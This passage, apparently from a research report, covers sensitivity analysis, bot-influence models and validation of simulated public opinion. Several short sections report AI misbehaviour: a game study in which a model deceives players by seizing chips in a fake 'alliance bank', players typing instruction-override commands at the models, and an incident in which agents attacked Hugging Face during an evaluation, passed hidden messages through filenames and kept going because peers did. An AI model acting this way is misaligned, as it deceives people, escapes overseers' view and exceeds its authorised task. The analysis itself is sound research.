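Changing one parameter at a time can fail badly when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the version of the game where people return only when others remind them, attention is x* = 1 − d/s, or zero if d is at least as large as s. With a reminder rate s of 0.1 and a reach of 8, attention is zero. It stays at zero if only the reach is cut to 2 or only s is raised to 0.4, but making both changes together raises it to 0.75. A researcher who tried only the separate changes would wrongly conclude that neither parameter matters.

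Running every combination would reveal this, but five values of ten parameters make almost ten million combinations.

### Morris screening and Sobol indices

Morris screening is a compromise that needs relatively few simulation runs. The researcher starts from a random combination of parameter values, changes one parameter by a set step and records how much the outcome changes. They then change the next parameter without resetting the first, and continue until every parameter has changed once. Repeating this from other random starting points gives several measured effects for each parameter, each taken with the other parameters at different values.

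The plain average of those effects, μ, shows their direction. The average size, ignoring sign, μ*, shows how much the parameter matters even if it raises the outcome at some settings and lowers it at others. The spread, σ, shows whether the effect changes from setting to setting. In the reminder version of the game, raising the reach from 2 to 8 lowers attention by 0.6 when s = 0.5 and has no effect when s = 0.1. With just those two measurements, μ is −0.3 and μ* is 0.3, and the large spread indicates that the effect of reach depends on something else. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), the method sorts parameters into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with non-linear effects or interactions. It can't distinguish non-linear effects from interactions.

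Sobol indices put a figure on interactions. The variance of an outcome measures how widely it spreads when all the parameters vary over their ranges. The Sobol index of r is the share of that variance which would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of r:

S = Var(average of x* for each value of r) / Var(x*)

Any variance that the single-parameter indices don't account for comes from interactions between parameters. Here are the shares for the attention game, assuming that every value in the ranges is equally likely and that s has the same range as r.

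| How distracted people return | Return rate alone | Reach alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On their own | 57% | 43% | under 1% |
| Only through others | 43% | 45% | 12% |

These shares depend on the chosen ranges as much as on the model. If better data narrowed r to between 0.25 and 0.35, its share under the first rule would fall from 57% to about 6% with the same formula. A paper that reports a parameter "hardly matters" should therefore give the range over which it was varied.

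Computing Sobol indices for k parameters takes N(k + 2) model runs, where N is in the hundreds or thousands (*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, 2025). With ten parameters and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. *SSRCA* (2025) cites estimates of roughly 10 runs per parameter for Morris screening and 1,000 for Sobol indices, or about 100 and 10,000 runs for ten parameters. One simulated day of the mayoral election on Mastodon, with 20 language-model agents, cost $10 in 2024. At $10 per run, Morris screening of ten parameters would cost about $1,000, and a Sobol analysis about $100,000 to $120,000. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) started with Morris screening because it had many inputs to test and Sobol indices would have taken too many runs. It describes a common sequence in which researchers screen all the parameters first, then compute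 Sobol indices for the few that matter most.

The standard indices assume that the parameters are independent and that the outcome is a single number. Attackers who adapt would break the first assumption, because an operator who sees people returning quickly to the dam will probably post more, which ties c to r. Shapley effects, a related method, allow for dependent inputs. A researcher can satisfy the second assumption by choosing a summary such as attention on day 30 or its lowest point, but these can give opposite verdicts, as the choice of rules showed.

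Rules are harder to vary than numbers. A detective's accuracy, for example, can be varied only in games that have a detective. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) reports the same problem with farmers' decisions, where some choices exist only if the farmer has made an earlier one, and judges variance-based methods inadequate for such models. The wording of a prompt, which can change what language-model agents do, has no numerical scale. In practice, researchers have to rerun the analysis under each alternative rule.

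### Averages near a tipping point

Under the two-reminder rule with a reach of 1, attention ends at 79% if it starts above 21% and at zero if it starts below. If half the simulated towns start at 10% and half at 30%, the average final attention is about 40%, although every town ends at either zero or 79%. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly think that a large minority in a typical town still cares about the dam.

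Variance also fails to show that outcomes form two clusters, because it measures only how spread out they are. Sobol indices have the same problem because they divide up that variance. *Sensitivity analysis methodologies for analysing emergence using agent-based models* (ten Broeke, 2017) found that standard methods fall short for models with tipping points. It recommended varying one parameter at a time to find those points, then using a method that varies all the parameters.

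Researchers can plot a histogram of final outcomes at each setting from the existing runs. If the outcomes form two clusters, it is more useful to report the share of runs in each cluster and the typical outcome within it. Researchers can then examine separately which parameters make a town more likely to collapse and which affect how well it does if it survives.

### Chance and unmeasured numbers

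Most of these simulations also contain random events, so two runs with identical parameters can end differently. If the majority wins a share p of n independent games, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 games and about 31 for 10 games. A margin of 1 point takes nearly 10,000 games. The formula for these margins is unreliable when the observed win rate is near 0% or 100%. For a side that wins ten games out of ten, it gives a margin of zero, even though a majority that really loses a quarter of its games would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time.

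In the Werewolf games with a Jester, described earlier, the Jester's win rate ranged from 30% to 70% across six groups of ten games. If its true win rate had been 55% in every group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 40 points between the highest and lowest groups, so the differences need no other explanation.

Running more games shrinks this margin but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about r and c. A million games with r = 0.3 and c = 4 would give an almost exact result for those two values, but they wouldn't show whether real people return at a rate of 0.1 or 0.5. Reporting only the margin of error from chance therefore makes the result look far more certain than it is.

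Random differences between runs can also be mistaken for the effect of a parameter. To guard against this, Bicker, Schmieding and Kühn (2024), in *Hybrid metapopulation agent-based epidemiological models for efficient insight on the individual scale*, averaged 112 runs at each setting before measuring any effects and included two dummy parameters that the model ignores. Any apparent effect of a dummy is due to chance, so a real parameter's effect has to be larger. These precautions are worth copying because, according to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), eFAST, a popular variance-based method, wrongly attributed random variation to the parameters of stochastic models.

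### Two models of bots that disagree

Even a complete sensitivity analysis covers only one model. Two models of social bots give very different impressions of how an operator should behave. Both were published before language models could run bot accounts.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) simulated the spiral of silence, a theory that people who feel outnumbered stop voicing their opinion, which makes others who share it feel outnumbered too. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2–4% of the network could tip the climate of opinion in two cases out of three, depending on the bots' position and the network's density. Without bots, each side should come to dominate an evenly split population about half the time. If "tip" means that the bots' side comes out on top, the bots raised its chances from about a half to two-thirds.

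Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the agents' rules and set them out in detail. Each agent has a fixed opinion, for or against, and a fixed tendency to censor itself, between 0 and 1. It speaks when its confidence is above that tendency. At each step it compares the neighbours who openly agree with it (n_s) with those who openly disagree (n_o), and adds

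δ = (n_s − n_o)/(n_s + n_o)

to a running total ĉ, which cannot fall below zero. Silent neighbours don't count. Confidence is then a rising function of ĉ, printed as 2/(1 + e^(−ĉ)). As printed, confidence never falls below 1 and nobody would ever go silent, so the program presumably subtracts 1.

With that correction, an agent whose total is 0.5 has a confidence of 0.24. If one of its speaking neighbours agrees and three disagree, δ is −0.5, so its confidence drops to zero and it stops talking. Its allies then have one fewer supporter. A bot in this model is a neighbour who never goes silent, so a few bots can start a cascade.

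Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a bot spreads its belief further when it has fewer contacts and posts less. They used Axelrod's model of cultural influence. Each of 144 agents on a ring is linked to its 12 nearest neighbours and holds three beliefs, each with three possible values. When one agent sends a belief to another, the receiver adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common, so agents who share none can't influence each other. A single bot, whose beliefs never change, holds one belief that no other agent starts with.

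A bot that posts constantly quickly turns its contacts into copies of itself. They then have too little in common with their other friends to pass on the bot's belief. A bot that posts less often changes its contacts slowly enough that they stay similar to their friends and pass the belief on to them.

Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the bot's share of all messages, each from 5% to 95%, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. Their fullest regression predicts that the weakest bot converts about 94% of the population and that the strongest still converts about 56%. Even the weakest bot, which sends 5% of all messages among 144 agents, posts nearly eight times as much as an ordinary agent. Outcomes also varied most in the conditions where bots did best on average, so a weak bot's success was harder to predict than its average suggests.

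| | Ross and colleagues | Keijzer and Mäs |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Whether people speak; opinions are fixed | What people believe; everyone always speaks |
| Who can escape influence | Nobody with a neighbour who speaks | Anyone who shares no belief with the sender |
| Bots | 2–4% of the network | One |
| What counts as success | The bots' opinion dominates what people say in public | People hold the bot's belief once no further change is possible |

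Most of the disagreement follows from the second row. In the model of silence, a loud bot can't alienate anyone, so making it louder never backfires. Agents in the model of beliefs never fall silent, so a bot can't win by intimidating them. No choice of parameters in either program would produce the other's result. The two findings may be compatible, and Keijzer and Mäs suggest that combining the mechanisms could amplify both effects.

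Which people a bot should reach also depends on the model. Ross and colleagues found that the most central actor in the network determined the final consensus in most runs. In Keijzer and Mäs's networks, a bot linked to the half of the population with the fewest contacts was as effective as one linked to the half with the most.

Cabrera and colleagues varied the parameters of the silence model one at a time, without bots. The starting distributions of confidence and self-censorship made almost no difference, but the split of opinion mattered. When fewer than about 30% of agents held the minority opinion, practically none of them still voiced it at the end. The 2–4% figure comes from a highly polarised population, and so few bots seem unlikely to rescue an opinion that only a fifth of people hold.

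Keijzer and Mäs changed several rules, including whether agents message one contact or all of them, and the arrangement of the network. The effect mostly held, but it reversed when the bot was linked only to the one-twelfth of the population with the fewest contacts, where posting more helped the bot. They did not test random changes of belief, which they say could alter the predictions. Their simulations also run until no more change is possible, which favors a bot whose influence builds slowly. The petition to repair the dam closes on day 30, and a bot that posts often and converts its contacts quickly might do more damage by then.

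### When less communication helps

Advice to a majority can depend on parameters just as strongly. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations in which scientists were more likely to agree on the truth if they saw fewer of their colleagues' results. This would suggest that a community can protect itself by talking less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model over a much wider range of values.

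The agents choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and the agents know this. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the agents don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each round, every agent gives its preferred treatment to n patients, sees its own results and those of its neighbours, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If every agent comes to prefer A, nobody tests B any more, so the agents never correct their mistake.

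In Zollman's runs, B worked 50.1% of the time, so an agent who tries it on 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. In a complete network, where every agent sees all the results, a run of such bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon B at once. In a cycle, where each agent sees only two neighbours' results, some agents don't see the bad results and keep testing B.

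If B works 51% of the time, only about 25% of batches are misleading, far fewer than at 50.1%. With ten agents and 1,000 patients each, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points at 51% and disappeared from 52.5% upwards. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting, so chance can't explain the lack of a sizeable gap. Larger communities also benefited less from the cycle. With 100 agents and B at 50.1%, agents found the truth in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the cycle, but they took an average of 20 rounds in the complete network and 1,977 in the cycle.

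Sparse communication helped noticeably only where learning was hard, with few agents, little data per round and nearly equal treatments. Zollman wrote that the ranking of the networks stayed the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in this model, so he may strictly be right, but the difference was too small to detect over most of the range they explored. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, more exploratory agents did better in the complete network, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage also faded as learning became easier.

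They also cite work by Holman and Bruner in which biased agents try to sway the community towards their own view, which is the case closest to a strategic minority. Better-connected networks did better in that work. A majority that cut its communication to avoid honest results that mislead by chance might therefore make itself easier to manipulate.

Rosenstock and colleagues argue that nobody knows which real communities fall inside the narrow range, so the result deserves less confidence than it would if it held almost everywhere. They don't conclude that the effect is unreal, and two experiments with people gave some evidence for something similar. Stubborn or exploratory scientists who keep testing both options would solve the same problem without anyone having to ignore good data.

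### What a robust finding looks like

A finding is robust if it holds throughout a stated region of parameter space, still holds when the rules change, and is reported along with the places where it fails. Keijzer and Mäs come fairly close to this standard, since they tested other networks and forms of communication and reported the reversal. But they did not vary the number of agents or the number of beliefs in the tests they describe.

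In the attention game, the region can be calculated exactly. The table uses the ranges from the start of this section and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each return rate. Everyone starts out attentive.

| How distracted people return | Share of the range in which more than half stay attentive |
|---|---|
| On their own | 62.5% |
| Through one other person | 19% |
| After reminders from two people | 1% |

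The majority wins under all three rules in 1% of the range, and the minority wins under all three in 37.5%. In the remaining three-fifths, the winner depends on how people return. These shares are not probabilities, because we don't know whether real values are spread evenly over the range.

When people have only one way to return to the dam, the minority always wins if d, the rate at which it distracts people, is larger than the return rate. This no longer holds when people both return on their own and remind one another. With each of those rates at 0.3, more than half the town stays attentive until d reaches 0.45. The claim should therefore be published with the condition that people have only one way back.

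## Do results from artificial agents carry over to people?

A result can hold at every parameter setting in a simulation and still fail when people take part. An example from early 2026 involves So Long Sucker, a board game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Its four players form alliances that no rule enforces, and because only one player can win, the winner has to betray somebody.

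*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes two rounds of games. In the first, language models played 146 games against one another. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games, 40% of the medium ones and 70% of the longest. One of its tricks was to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" that it later declared closed. In the second round, members of the public each faced three models. People won 88.4% of the 605 completed games, and Gemini 3 Flash's win rate was 3.7%.

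### One person against three models

The project's developers conclude that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people. Judging by their figures, they hardly tested it on people. The alliance bank came up only seven times in about 600 games against human players, so most of them never had a chance to see through it.

The models also had no common goal. A model that captured a pile attacked another model 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen randomly among its three opponents. The developers attribute the human wins mainly to this infighting. In effect, the person was a minority facing a majority of three models that failed to unite, so the games are weak evidence about whether a coordinated group of AI accounts could fool a human majority.

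Gemini's fall from 70% to 3.7% was less unusual than it looks. The three models in each game with people won 11.6% of the time between them, an average of 3.9% each, so Gemini did about as well as the average model. The 70% probably comes from a small sample. The published percentages fit 100 short games, 20 medium ones and 10 long ones, and adding the 16 games that Gemini played against copies of itself makes exactly 146. If so, Gemini won seven of ten long games, and its true win rate in them could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

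Only about 10% of sessions ended in a completed game, so people might have quit when they were losing. The developers reply that the person had already been eliminated in only 20 of 2,900 abandoned games, but someone can be losing badly before anyone is eliminated. Even if everyone who left after reaching turn 20 is assumed to have lost, people still won 48% of the games counted (535 of 1,117), almost twice the 25% expected for each of four equal players.

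The developers' own figures don't support some of their more detailed claims. They say that mixed teams of models are harder to beat, because people won only 60% of games against one such team, but that team played just five games. Over 226 games, another mixed team did no better than three copies of Gemini 3 Flash. They also say that people singled out the model Kimi K2, which received 51% of human attacks. But Kimi K2 filled about 55% of the AI seats in the games whose line-ups they list, so people attacked it slightly less than chance would predict. The totals are also inconsistent, since 146 and 605 games add up to 751, but the headline figure is 698. The study is informal and self-published, and it used small or inexpensive models that were well behind the best models of late 2026.

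Still, people beat these models by a margin that such errors can't explain, and Gemini's success against other models did not carry over to people. It is less clear whether people won by resisting deception or by making better moves on the board. Switching off the chat in half the games would help to separate the two. In 12 games, people also typed commands telling the models to ignore their earlier instructions, which a simulated public that stays in its role would be unlikely to try. No model obeyed, and all of these players won anyway.

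### People under the model's own rules

A fairer test gives people the same choices and rewards as the simulated agents. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) did this with a voting game. In each game, two parties of 12 players had four minutes in which they could change their voting intentions. If a party got more than 60% of the final vote, its members each earned 2 and the losers each earned 0.5. If neither party passed 60%, everyone got nothing. Players therefore wanted their own party to win, but preferred losing to deadlock.

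Each player saw a running poll of only a few others, and the researchers controlled whose intentions appeared in each poll. Suppose two parties have 12 players each, and every player sees a poll of six players and appears in six polls. Each party then fills 72 of the 144 places. The yellow party can use its 72 places to fill four of the six in 18 polls. Purple then has two places in each of those polls and all six in the remaining six polls. Yellow appears to be the majority in 18 of the 24 polls, although the parties are equal in size and equally visible. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

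They measure it in two steps. If Δ is the share of a player's poll that comes from the player's own party, the player's influence assortment is

a = Δ if Δ ≥ ½, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise

The influence gap is one party's average value of *a* minus the other's. Suppose the 18 polls in the example belong to all 12 yellow players and six purple ones. Yellow's average is then 0.67. Six purple players are at −0.67 and six are at 1, so purple's average is 0.17. The gap is 0.5, the same as in the experiment.

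Stewart and colleagues fitted a simple model of a voter to games without a gap. Its six parameters are the probabilities that a voter backs their own party when the poll predicts a win, a loss or deadlock, early or late in the game. They then used the model to predict the results of four other arrangements and tested those predictions. In all, 2,520 people recruited online took part. In two of the arrangements, six of the 24 players were bots that always backed their own party.

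| Arrangement | Favoured party's vote share, predicted | Observed | Games reaching a decision, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 50% | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| Polls favour one party | 60% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Bots favour one party | 56% | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| Both parties in echo chambers | 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

(Where the arrangement favours neither party, the vote share is yellow's.)

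People behaved much as the model predicted, though the match was slightly weaker when the arrangement favoured one side. The 53% result with bots was just below the model's 95% range of 54–59%, and the party with the bots did not win significantly more often than its rival (p = 0.2).

The bots did more to prevent a decision than to win one for their party. With bots favouring one party, groups reached a decision in 18% of games, compared with 55% when the polls were balanced. Deadlock is enough for an operator who wants the town below the dam to do nothing. But the six bots made up a quarter of the 24 players, and the same share in the town would take more than 330 fake accounts, not 50.

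These predictions probably worked because the voter model came from people in nearly the same situation. Centola and colleagues' prediction of a tipping point near 25% had the same advantage. Stewart and colleagues go further by putting their simulated voters on much larger networks, where gerrymandering shifted the vote by up to 40% and could let a party beat a rival twice its size. No one has tested these results with people. The team also found influence gaps in real networks, including online political discussions before US elections. Such a gap shows who hears from whom, but not that it changed any votes.

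### Hidden saboteurs

*Robust coordination in adversarial social networks* (Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues, 2021) also used a human minority. The team recruited 556 people online, who played 1,080 games of up to a minute each. In each game, twenty ordinary players tried to agree on a colour, red or green, while zero, two or five hidden saboteurs tried to stop them. Players could see only their neighbours in a network. Ordinary players each earned a 20-cent bonus if they all agreed, and saboteurs each earned 40 cents if they didn't. Nobody told the players how many saboteurs there were, and the group could not expel anyone, so the game is closer to the town than Mafia is.

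Groups without saboteurs agreed in 58% of games, and saboteurs lowered that rate. Part of the damage required no deception. In 34% of the games with five saboteurs, removing the saboteurs would have disconnected the remaining players, so some information could travel only through a saboteur. If such a network split into two halves that each agreed on a colour 58% of the time, and the two colours matched by chance half the time, the whole group would agree in 17% of games (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.5). The observed rate was slightly lower, at 14–15%.

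Letting neighbours send messages raised the rate of agreement by a relative 23.5% without saboteurs, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five, even though saboteurs could send messages too. An earlier experiment, which displayed a bar showing how close the whole group was to agreement, had found that talking to neighbours was of limited use. Hajaj and colleagues removed the bar and suggest that this made messages more useful. Small differences in the rules can change results for people, as they do for simulated agents.

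Earlier simulations had predicted that a few trusted players, known to be honest, would help a great deal. In the experiment with people, they made almost no difference overall, and clearly helped only when there were five saboteurs and players could talk. The simulations had assumed that nobody could attack a trusted player, but in the experiment saboteurs could mislead trusted players, who didn't know who the saboteurs were either. This result is a warning against relying on a list of verified residents to protect the petition. Such a list might still help, because in the experiment only a trusted player's neighbours could see that the player was trustworthy, whereas the cleared citizens in Mafia know one another and can act as a group.

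Human saboteurs showed restraint. They sent 0.78 messages per game, while ordinary players sent 1.11. They recommended the locally less popular colour more often than other players did, but only when the local majority was small. Hajaj and colleagues suggest that the saboteurs were trying to stay hidden, though reluctance to spoil the game for others could also explain their restraint. The liar in the gossip game, by contrast, lies in every message. A simulation that gives manipulators no reason to hold back may overstate how much manipulation they attempt and make them too easy to catch.

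The experiment's 1,080 games are much weaker evidence than 1,080 games played by separate groups would be, because each session ran 50 to 65 games with the same pool of players. The saboteurs also couldn't recognise one another, so they couldn't coordinate in the way that makes a swarm worrying.

Hajaj and colleagues then built simulated players from the data, with separate statistical models for choosing a first colour and for switching. In their simulations, saboteurs gained a lot from a good position in the network, even when the researchers had first placed the trusted players as well as possible. But they simulated only games without messages, because it was not clear how to model conversation, so the simulations leave out what helped human groups most.

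### Are models easier to influence than people?

Language-model agents could supply the missing conversation if they influenced one another about as much as people do, but Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* that they don't. The paper appeared in *npj Complexity* in November 2026 and led to news reports such as Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026).

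Hitz and colleagues gave five language models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier studies. In one, 277 people considered energy policies and saw what share of others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app and saw how many of their contacts already used it. The models generally had lower adoption thresholds than people, meaning they adopted something when fewer others had done so.

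A small difference in thresholds can have a large effect on a group. Take ten people who all see one another, and let each switch to a new app once a certain number of others have done so:

0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

In this made-up example, the first person switches to the app unprompted, the second follows, and then the third. The next two people each need to see four users, and there are only three, so the app stops spreading. If an AI agent that needs to see only three users replaces one of those two people, it switches, which makes four users, and everyone else follows in turn. Where thresholds are further apart, one such replacement would change almost nothing.

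Hitz and colleagues ran 155,520 simulations on 18 networks of real friendships between American teenagers, with varying shares of artificial agents. More agents generally meant that a behaviour spread further. The models answered structured questions but did not talk to anyone, and the researchers did not release any agents on a real platform. The evidence that models answer these questions differently from people is therefore stronger than the evidence about what happens when models and people interact.

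In simulations of manipulation, a public made of language models may adopt new ideas too easily, which would bias results in the manipulator's favour whenever the manipulator introduces the new idea. But the same readiness would help a warning spread. An agent with a low threshold follows a few early adopters, whereas the strong conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured can protect an existing consensus.

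Field experiments can check such claims without running a harmful campaign. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) compared human and artificial influence on a real platform by giving Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either humans or bots. But the awards were a friendly gesture, and a covert campaign would hide which accounts were bots.

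### From one conversation to a whole town

People don't resist AI messages altogether, so much of the worry about manipulation remains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, includes the comparison with professional canvassers described earlier. The AI moved attitudes by about 12.8 percentage points, while the 19 canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9. The AI also beat laypeople and elite competitive debaters. These findings are hard to reconcile with reading the So Long Sucker result as evidence that people are immune to AI persuasion. The two tasks differ greatly, because a chatbot arguing for a cause doesn't have to win a board game against the person it is talking to.

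Yet how much an advantage in one conversation affects a group depends on what people do for one another afterwards. The AI moved attitudes about 1.9 times as far as the canvassers did. Suppose a fake account run by AI is also 1.9 times as good at distracting people as one run by a person. In the attention game, the chance of being distracted would rise from 0.2 to about 0.37 per round. If people return to the dam on their own at a rate of 0.3, attention falls from 60% to 45%. If they return only when others remind them, it falls from 33% to zero.

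Real discussions differ from experiments in several other ways. Forum users can scroll past an AI's posts, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to hold a conversation. In a private exchange, a chatbot can answer every objection before anyone else speaks, but on the forum a neighbour can point out that the engineer's report contradicts it. Groups can also magnify persuasion, because a resident the AI convinces may convince others it never reached. Studies of isolated conversations can't measure either of these group effects. Measuring them would take experiments that assign whole groups to face a persuader or not, then compare the groups' decisions.

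### A real distraction campaign

In the best-documented campaign of distraction, the Chinese government used human writers, known as the "50 Cent Party". King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that the posts avoided controversial issues and arguments with sceptics, although many observers had believed that the writers argued for the government's side in online debates. They estimated that the government fabricated as many as 448 million posts a year, according to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*. King's summary, *Fabricating News In Chinese Social Media*, describes most of the posts as cheerleading for China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime.

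In most of the simulations described so far, the manipulator says things that an opponent could in principle show to be false. The mafioso denies his role, the liar in the gossip game praises itself, and the Red Agent in the debunking simulation spreads misinformation. A post celebrating a revolutionary hero, like those in the campaign, contains nothing to debunk, so a fact-checker or a lie detector would have little to work on. Defences that depend on catching falsehoods could therefore look much stronger in simulations than they would be against such a campaign.

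The Chinese case is weaker evidence that distraction works. King and colleagues inferred the purpose of the operation from the content of its posts, and a government can pay for a campaign that achieves little. Even a proven effect in China would not show that someone running 50 accounts on a town forum could achieve the same, because the Chinese government can also steer discussion through censorship. Researchers did measure the effect of the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, and they detected no change in opinions or turnout.

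Artificial agents have coordinated outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how they used filenames in a compromised software system as a hidden message board, and how one agent justified continuing because its peers were doing so. This makes it more plausible that a swarm could organise itself without a human plan. But the agents influenced only one another and did not try to manipulate the public, so the incident is not evidence of how people would respond to manipulation.

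### What toy worlds leave out

Most of the simulations in these studies contain only a network, some agents and a goal. A real town has much more, and each thing left out can bias the result in either direction.

| Left out | How this may overstate the minority's success | How this may understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A safety regulator could order the repair even if the petition failed | The minority might need to mislead only one official |
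| Offline ties | Residents talk at work and drive past the dam, which reminds them of it | People can carry the parking quarrel to neighbours who never read the forum |
| Competing media | A newspaper can keep reporting on the dam | Other news may already have left the dam with little attention to lose |
| Stakes | People may hold on to a concern when their homes are at risk | Real operators may try harder than players who earn 40 cents, and resisting them may cost more |
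| Changing membership | Residents can leave a forum that fake accounts have taken over | Newcomers have not learned to recognise the manipulation, and new accounts can replace banned ones |

The first three omissions probably make the simulated minority look too strong in the case of the dam. A physical danger gives people reminders that don't depend on the forum, and an engineer's report creates duties for officials. The simulation might instead understate the minority's strength when people can't see the threat for themselves and no institution is responsible for it.

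A majority can lose what it has learned when its members change, much as it can when attackers keep changing tactics. In one version of the attention game, people gradually become immune to distraction. If newcomers who are attentive but not immune replace 5% of the town each round, attention settles at about 70%, so a majority that needs 75% loses permanently.

The effect of low stakes is harder to judge, because they reduce both the reasons to resist and the risks of resisting. Players who lose a few cents by giving up have little reason to resist, but they also face no harassment if they speak up. Raising the rewards in an experiment would test only part of this, because a bonus payment is a poor substitute for social risks such as a quarrel with neighbours.

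Tabletop games about AI bring back some of these missing parts. Human players take the roles of governments, companies, the public or the AI, and they can bargain, panic or change sides. But a referee decides what the AI can do and whether its plans succeed. If the referee thinks people are easy to manipulate, the AI's attempts to manipulate them will succeed. The games can reveal moves a programmer would have missed, which researchers could add to a simulation. A win for the AI is evidence of what the referee found plausible, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of what an AI could do to a real public.

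## How can such a simulation be validated?

A simulation's purpose determines how closely it must match the part of the world it represents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, adopt the standard that a model's output should be accurate enough for its intended use, in the situations it is meant for. A model of the town below the dam might be accurate enough to show that distraction is possible, but too crude for the moderators to rely on when choosing a defence.

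The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, with the strongest claim that each one supports.

| Evidence | What researchers may then claim |
|---|---|
| Verified code: tests show that the program does what its description says | These rules, as programmed, produce this result |
| Independent re-implementation: a second team gets the same result from the description alone | The result comes from the described rules, and probably not from a bug or an unstated detail |
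| Individual calibration: single agents respond as people did when researchers measured them | The agents are reasonable stand-ins for people in the situations measured |
| Several group patterns that nobody fitted the model to | The model's mechanism is a serious candidate for explaining those patterns |
| Prediction of a human experiment that has not yet taken place | The model can forecast groups like those in the experiment |
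| Prediction in the field | The model can inform decisions about similar real settings |

A model can pass a late test without passing every earlier one. For example, Stewart and colleagues' simulated voter is a crude model of a person, but it predicted fairly well how people would vote in new games.

No study of manipulation described so far reports a successful real-world forecast. Researchers could attempt one without running a harmful campaign. If a platform announces that it will remove a network of fake accounts, researchers could publish a forecast of how attention to each topic will change, then compare it with what happens.

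Code is easier to verify when the correct result is known in advance. In the attention game, attention should stay at 1 when the minority is switched off, and it should settle at 0.60 under rule A with r = 0.3 and d = 0.2. For language-model agents, researchers also need to check what text the program put in each prompt and whether the agents followed their assigned roles. Nasim and Fay's vaccine campaigner would fail this check because it mostly argued against its assigned claim, even though the code ran correctly.

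### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

A second team can rebuild a model only if its description is complete. The usual format for such a description is the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which a group of modellers led by the ecologist Volker Grimm published in 2006 and has revised since. The protocol's seven elements are shown here for the town.

| ODD element | In the town below the dam |
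|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To find out whether 50 accounts can stop the petition, with a list of the observed patterns the model should reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Residents, each with an attention, a belief and a signature; covert accounts; 30 steps of one day |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who acts first each day, and whether residents see today's posts or yesterday's |
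| Design concepts | What agents can sense, how they learn and adapt, and what the program leaves to chance |
| Initialisation | Attention at 0.4 and no signatures |
| Input data | Outside events, such as a newspaper report on day 12 |
| Submodels | The exact formula or prompt for getting distracted, returning and signing |

The ODD format makes it harder to leave out details that seem trivial, such as the missing rule for ties in the model that Edmonds and Hales re-examined. That rule would belong under submodels. But using ODD doesn't show that a model is right, because a researcher can give a complete and accurate description of a false model.

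Language models create a further difficulty because their behaviour can depend on how a prompt is formatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. The rate of cooperation differed by 76 percentage points between two of the formats. The same change in format shifted another model's cooperation rate by only 1 point.

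Two teams could therefore follow the same description and reach opposite conclusions about cooperation. Publishing the exact prompts lets others repeat the result, but they also repeat any quirks in the wording. A good re-implementation would run the original prompts first, then prompts that the second team wrote from the description without seeing the originals.

Some sensitivity to wording is realistic, because people also respond to how a researcher frames a game. But the format of a persona description, such as bullet points, has no counterpart in real people, so a large effect from it is almost certainly an artefact. Ye and colleagues want the amount of checking to match the claim, with modest checks for a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis, more for a claim about causes, and the most for policy advice. This seems right, but robustness is not enough, because a simulated public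 could give the same answer in every format and still behave nothing like people.

### Why one familiar pattern is weak evidence

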